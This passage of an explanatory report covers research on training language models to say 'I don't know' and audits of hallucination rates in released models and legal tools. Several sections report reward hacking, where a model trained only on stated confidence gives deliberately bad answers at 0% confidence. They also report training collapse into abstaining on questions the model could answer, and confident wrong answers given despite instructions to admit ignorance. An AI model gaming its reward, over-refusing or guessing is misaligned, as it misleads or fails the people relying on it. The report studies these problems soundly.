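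|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

(Rounding makes some cells add up to 99 or 101.)

Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing over a narrow range of rewards, roughly as the formula predicts for a model that can hardly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When it had to answer, Granite was right about 47% of the time. If it had a 47% chance of being right on every question, the best policy would be to answer all of them at a threshold of 37.5% and none at 50%.

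Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without severely harming accuracy. For Qwen, whether this holds depends on which model is the baseline. Among the trained versions, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.3 avoided 29 wrong answers and lost 13 right ones. But the untrained model with the fifth option already did well. Compared with it, training with a reward of 0 lost about 10 right answers and avoided no wrong ones, while a reward of 0.3 lost about 17 right answers and avoided about 17 wrong ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

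Wei and colleagues found a more gradual tradeoff in *TruthRL*, using Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 lost about 1 right answer per 100 questions and avoided 7 or 8 wrong ones. Raising it again to 0.5 lost another 6 right answers and avoided fewer than 4 more wrong ones.

Developers can also adjust the penalty for a wrong answer during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that leading models almost never abstained when a prompt warned of severe penalties, so they instead trained models with penalties of different sizes. When a model answered "I don't know", they passed the question to another model or asked the same model again.

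Both approaches fix the threshold during training, but users may need different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method for training a model to adjust to a confidence target in the prompt. According to the paper, an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model did not learn to change its behavior with the target.

### Rewarding an honest confidence figure

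Another approach keeps the model answering and trains it to state an accurate confidence, which a separate program can compare with any threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. In the example of the minor painter, "1912" has a 67% chance of being right and "1921" has 24%. The possible replies earn:

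| Answer and stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912", 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.34 |
| "1912", 67% | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| "1912", 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "1921", 24% | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.06 |

The best reply gives the more likely answer with its true probability. An answer with probability p of being correct scores p² on average when the stated confidence is accurate, so the model can raise its score both by finding better answers and by stating its confidence honestly.

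Rewarding correct answers is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the model's stated confidence, accuracy fell to zero, because a deliberately bad answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. The usual alternative to the squared error, a logarithmic penalty, can cause the same failure even when correct answers are rewarded, because it grows without limit. In a small prediction game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. On ordinary questions, training with this penalty did not cause that failure, and the results were only slightly worse than with RLCR.

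The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some of the paragraphs needed for the answers removed. Training used a sampling temperature of 0.7, because GRPO needs varied answers, and testing used a temperature of zero.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
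| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

When training rewarded only right answers, the model's stated confidence was useless for deciding when to abstain. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. However, its AUROC was 69%, so a confidence threshold would still block many right answers along with the wrong ones. Its calibration error averaged 21 points on the other datasets, which would make any threshold chosen on HotpotQA unreliable there.

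The effect was smaller on the newer Qwen3-8B, where calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 36 points to 23. Later work has looked for better signals. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, measures confidence in the reasoning as well as in the final answer.

Damani and colleagues prove that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy, but the proof concerns the reply with the highest reward, which training may not reach. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the weight of the squared error traded accuracy against calibration and did not consistently improve both. It proposes rewarding differences in confidence during the reasoning instead of matching a confidence figure to the outcome.

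### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite abstained on every question, which maximized its reward because it could barely distinguish questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't. Training can also produce a model that always abstains even when a better policy is available.

*KARL* (2026) traces this to early training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The model gets many questions wrong at that stage, so most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", and each of these groups makes abstention more likely. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, even if training on other questions has since made it able to answer.

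If a model abstains on a question 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group will be abstentions 43% of the time. At a 99% abstention rate, this rises to 92%, so training rarely samples an answer, even when one would have earned a higher reward.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) argues mathematically that a collapse can also disable the penalty some training methods include for drifting too far from the original model, which might otherwise bring the answers back. The paper proposes a repair similar to RLCR, in which the model reports its doubt as a number instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The reward for being right must also have more weight than the calibration term. The formula above suggests one reason. With equal weights, raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward,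 so the model gains little reward for improving on hard questions.

*TIAR* instead bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model answers each question correctly. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models that answer from retrieved documents, also adapts the reward to the question. It reports that the model sometimes said "I don't know" to questions it got right in most of its other attempts.

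A bad grader can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and practically none correctly, and it abstained on the rest. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering look riskier than it is.

Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that never abstains, because it can strengthen only what the model already produces. On open mathematics questions, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, so Jha and colleagues' reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The trained model never abstained, and it got 66% of the questions right and 34% wrong.

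### Doubt without knowledge

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of the mathematics questions right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. They say this halved the wrong answers while lowering accuracy by about 10 points, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, it gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

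A model trained on random "I don't know" labels learns to say the phrase without connecting it to what it knows, and reinforcement learning did not reliably teach that connection. On the medical questions, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model trained this way declined 73% of questions and was right on about half of those it answered. Granite was about as accurate when it answered every question, so the trained model's abstentions seem to have been little better than random.

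Training a model to abstain on questions it gets wrong does not guarantee that it will abstain appropriately on new subjects. Wei and colleagues trained a model on CRAG by an R-Tuning method, relabelling a question "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. The model had solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems before this training, but afterwards it declined 91% and solved 2%. When trained on CRAG with the three-outcome reward instead, the model solved 85% of the same problems and gave fewer wrong answers than it did before training. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that abstention learned on medical questions transferred to a medical dataset the model had not seen.

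A model trained to abstain can also depend on the prompt telling it to do so. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers keep the instruction in the system prompt even after training a model to abstain.

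## Audits of released models and products

Companies seldom publish how they trained a commercial model to abstain, so outsiders have to test the finished product. These audits cover the large models most people use, which few of the training experiments do. But products differ in many ways besides how readily they say "I don't know", which limits what comparing them can establish.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

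Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The original version has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

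The models answer without documents or web search. The prompt contains instructions to give just the answer and to say clearly if the model doesn't know it, because that is better than a wrong answer. Every score therefore comes from a model with an "I don't know" fallback in its prompt.

Another model grades the replies. The correct value for coal coke is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted, and so does a reply that admits ignorance and then names two candidates. Two of the published measures follow from these grades:

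net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The net score is the effective reliability described earlier, multiplied by 100. It rewards answering whenever confidence is above 50%, although the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

The hallucination rate leaves right answers out altogether. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. The scores that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave in early 2026 for two Google models work out as follows for every 100 questions:

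| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 99.)

Gemini 3 Pro failed to get 44 questions right, and 40 of those failures (91%) were wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 45, of which about 22 (50%) were wrong answers. The older model had slightly higher accuracy, even though it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers.

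Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 91% means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nine times in ten, despite an instruction to admit ignorance. The rate leaves out correct answers, so it is higher than the share of answers that were wrong. Of the 96 right or wrong answers the model gave, 42% were wrong.

The rate can also rise while the number of wrong answers falls. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning too, and it got 47 questions right and 45 wrong, a rate of 85%. With more reasoning, it got 9 more right and 5 fewer wrong, but its rate rose to 91% because fewer questions were left for it to decline.

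Small differences in these scores mean little. At Gemini 3 Pro's launch in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave its net score as 13, and Artificial Analysis later listed 16. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Grok 4 also rose by about 2 points over the same period. A change in the questions or the grading is a more likely explanation than random sampling, because unrelated models all gained a little and Jackson and colleagues found that net scores hardly changed over ten repeated runs.

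The grading is strict in places. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the expected software version is "1.5.0", so a missing zero counts the same as an invented county in a court case.

The leaderboard can also contain mistakes, which the formulas help to catch. In early 2026 it listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%. But Jackson and colleagues had reported 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8 for this model, which implies about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of 49%.

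### The standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Net scores fell by 2 points on average.

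Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out a day later, has the top net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon is next with 11%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. So a model can be among the most knowledgeable available and still guess wrongly on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

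The published figures are enough to reconstruct how Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ. If Carbon gets a share x of the questions right, it gets 0.11(1 − x) wrong, and the difference between the two is 0.54. Solving for x gives 59%. For Fable 5.1, the wrong answers are simply 68 − 46, or 22. The last three columns give each model's total when a wrong answer costs half a point, one point or three points:

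| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 56 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 57 | 46 | 2 |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 101, and the totals use unrounded shares.)

Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but also about 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon therefore suits most factual work, though someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

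Argon has a lower rate than Carbon (4% against 11%), but it also gives fewer right answers. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it is at most 46, and with a rate of 4% its accuracy can't be much above 48%. Per 100 questions, Argon gives at least 9 fewer right answers than Carbon and at most 3 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice only where a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

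Scores from the two versions of the test don't belong in one ranking. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions at its launch in September and 4% on the revised test. Removing easy questions can't explain the drop, because the rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. The drop must come from the new or corrected questions, or from a change in the model or its settings, but the two figures alone aren't enough to determine which.

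In the old version, the rate for Google's models fell steadily, from 91% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% for Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's overall gain to fewer hallucinations. The rates for other companies' models have gone up and down. OpenAI's rates, for example, were 82% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1 and 80% for GPT-5.2, each at its highest listed reasoning setting.

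Leading models have nonetheless improved a great deal in a year. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, its paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave 36 right answers and 31 wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon gives 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The change in test version, worth about 2 points on average, explains very little of the improvement.

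### A leaderboard that pays for abstention

Artificial Analysis has moved partway towards the scoring change that Kalai and colleagues proposed for the main tests. Its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate).

Under this formula, a model can gain nothing by answering a question correctly instead of declining. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, a rate of 69%. If it correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of declining, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, which would add 0.10 to its Index score. But its rate would rise to 22 out of 31, or 71%, which would subtract about 0.11.

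The net score doesn't have this problem, since replacing an abstention with a right answer always adds a point. Its weakness is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth out of the 36 models they first tested. No real model came close to declining everything, and the most reticent attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25, while one that declined everything would still score 0.

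### Low rates and what they cost

MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the old version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. A late edition of the leaderboard lists it at 1%, far below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which led that edition in net score and accuracy.

The rate should be read alongside the model's accuracy. Other models with about a billion parameters, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, answered 4% to 7% of the same test correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B knows about as much as they do, it gives roughly 5 right answers and 1 wrong one per 100 questions and declines the other 94, which would make it safe but rarely helpful.

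Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often than its predecessor, and its hallucination rate rose to 50%. This doesn't show whether it is worse at factual questions, because some of the extra answers may have been right.

Some pairs of models show how little a large amount of guessing can bring in. OpenAI published one such pair in *Why language models hallucinate*, from the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The scores of Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on the original AA-Omniscience make another:

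| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| AA-Omniscience | gpt-oss-120B | 22 | 72 | 7 |
| AA-Omniscience | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17 | 22 | 61 |

(Declined includes partial answers on AA-Omniscience. Rounding makes one row add up to 101.)

On SimpleQA, the newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and 2 fewer right ones. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku gave 50 fewer wrong answers than gpt-oss-120B and 4 fewer right ones. Few of the prompts or training methods in the earlier sections did as well. By these figures, abstaining is better overall even if a wrong answer does only a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

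Both tests consist of hard questions, however, and both pairs compare different models. Haiku differs from the model it is paired with in its training data as well as its readiness to abstain. If Haiku would have got 25 questions right when forced to answer, its caution lost it 8 right answers, not 4. Neither Artificial Analysis nor OpenAI reports what a model would have answered if it hadn't abstained, so their figures can't separate justified abstention from over-abstention.

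### One model at different settings

A closer comparison holds the model constant. Many companies let customers switch a model's written reasoning on or off, and Artificial Analysis often tests both settings. These results are also from early 2026:

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 29 | 64 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | On | 38 | 32 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 45 | 42 | 13 |
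| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 46 | 33 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Off | 23 | 37 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | On | 34 | 42 | 23 |
| GLM-4.6 | Off | 21 | 52 | 27 |
| GLM-4.6 | On | 27 | 69 | 4 |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 99.)

All four models gave more right answers with reasoning, but its effect on abstention varied. GPT-5.1 declined to answer four times as often and gave half as many wrong answers. GLM-4.6 almost stopped declining, and it gave between two and three extra wrong answers for every extra right one.

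Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it worse at abstaining. In these scores, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 abstained more when they reasoned, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Perhaps some models use the extra text to check a doubtful answer, while others use it to construct one. Differences in training could well explain this, but companies haven't published enough about their methods for outsiders to tell.

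More reasoning can also add more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 mini got 22 questions right and 33 wrong at medium reasoning effort, and 24 right and 41 wrong at high effort. A developer who raises the effort to improve factual answers may mostly get more guesses.

Even a comparison like this applies only to the fields it tests. Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain. GPT-5 also helped write every question, which might favour OpenAI's models.

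### Conversations, citations and web search

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in three-turn conversations about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. This is closer to how people usually use chatbots than a single question with a one-word answer. The models have to cite a source for each factual claim. A program then searches the web for the source and checks whether its text supports the claim.

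Web search reduced hallucination, but the best combination in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. Search makes it easier to find real sources, but models still often attributed content to sources that didn't contain it.

In longer conversations, a model's early mistakes become part of the context for its later answers. A fallback that checks only the latest reply against the conversation so far would pass a claim that agrees with an earlier error.

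The models in *HalluHard* also invented more about obscure real things than about fictitious ones. This fits the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because an obscure real name may be just familiar enough to suppress the model's default tendency to decline to answer.

Tests that use only invented entities may make a fallback look more effective than it is. Including real but little-known people, cases and papers would give developers a better idea of how a product will behave.

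### Legal research tools

Some commercial legal research tools search a legal database and answer from what they find, and some vendors advertised these tools as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Hallucination-Free?* with about 200 legal questions, some of which contained a false premise. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

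Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of legal questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped, but much less than the vendors advertised.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate across all questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete replies to more than 60%, either declining to answer or citing no supporting source. Of the questions each tool answered in full, Lexis+ AI therefore hallucinated on about a fifth and Ask Practical Law AI on more than two fifths, so giving fewer full answers had not made those answers more trustworthy.

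The companies have changed these products since the tests, so the figures can't be used to judge the current versions. The comparison still shows why a buyer should ask for coverage as well as an error rate.

### News answers without a fallback

Chatbots can also stop declining questions over time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. Between its August 2024 and August 2025 audits, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, and the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

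| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Corrected it | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 65% | 0% |

For every 100 questions, the chatbots abstained 31 fewer times than before, corrected 14 more false claims and repeated 17 more. If repeating a false claim does as much harm as correcting one does good, readers were slightly worse off.

NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search. Chatbots that once declined to discuss events that came after their training can now look them up, but they sometimes find sites that exist to spread false claims. Joren and colleagues likewise found that models abstained less when supplied with documents.

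The audits don't prove that the missing abstentions caused the false claims. The models differed between the two years, and so did the questions, because NewsGuard uses claims that are current at the time of each audit. Some of its prompts also assume that the claim is true or ask for help in spreading it, which most readers would not do.

### How users react to expressed doubt

Audits measure a model's output, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on whether someone believes it. Wei Xing objected to abstention on commercial grounds, arguing that people want confident answers. Experiments on readers partly support that view, but they also show that doubt can benefit readers.

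In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person (e.g. "I'm not sure, but"), people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes.

An impersonal opening such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. With either wording, people still accepted some wrong answers. A vendor that cares only about confidence in its product would remove first-person expressions of doubt, and its users would then make more mistakes.

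Unlike an abstention, a doubtful answer such as "I'm not sure, but 1912" also gives the reader a year to confirm by looking up the painter. This is useful if checking is easy but risky if nobody checks.

People are poor at judging a model's reliability when its wording gives no indication of it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's explanations of its answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate.

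When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy improved, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A confidence score can therefore help determine how an answer is worded, as well as whether to block it. But wrong answers with high confidence scores will still sound confident.
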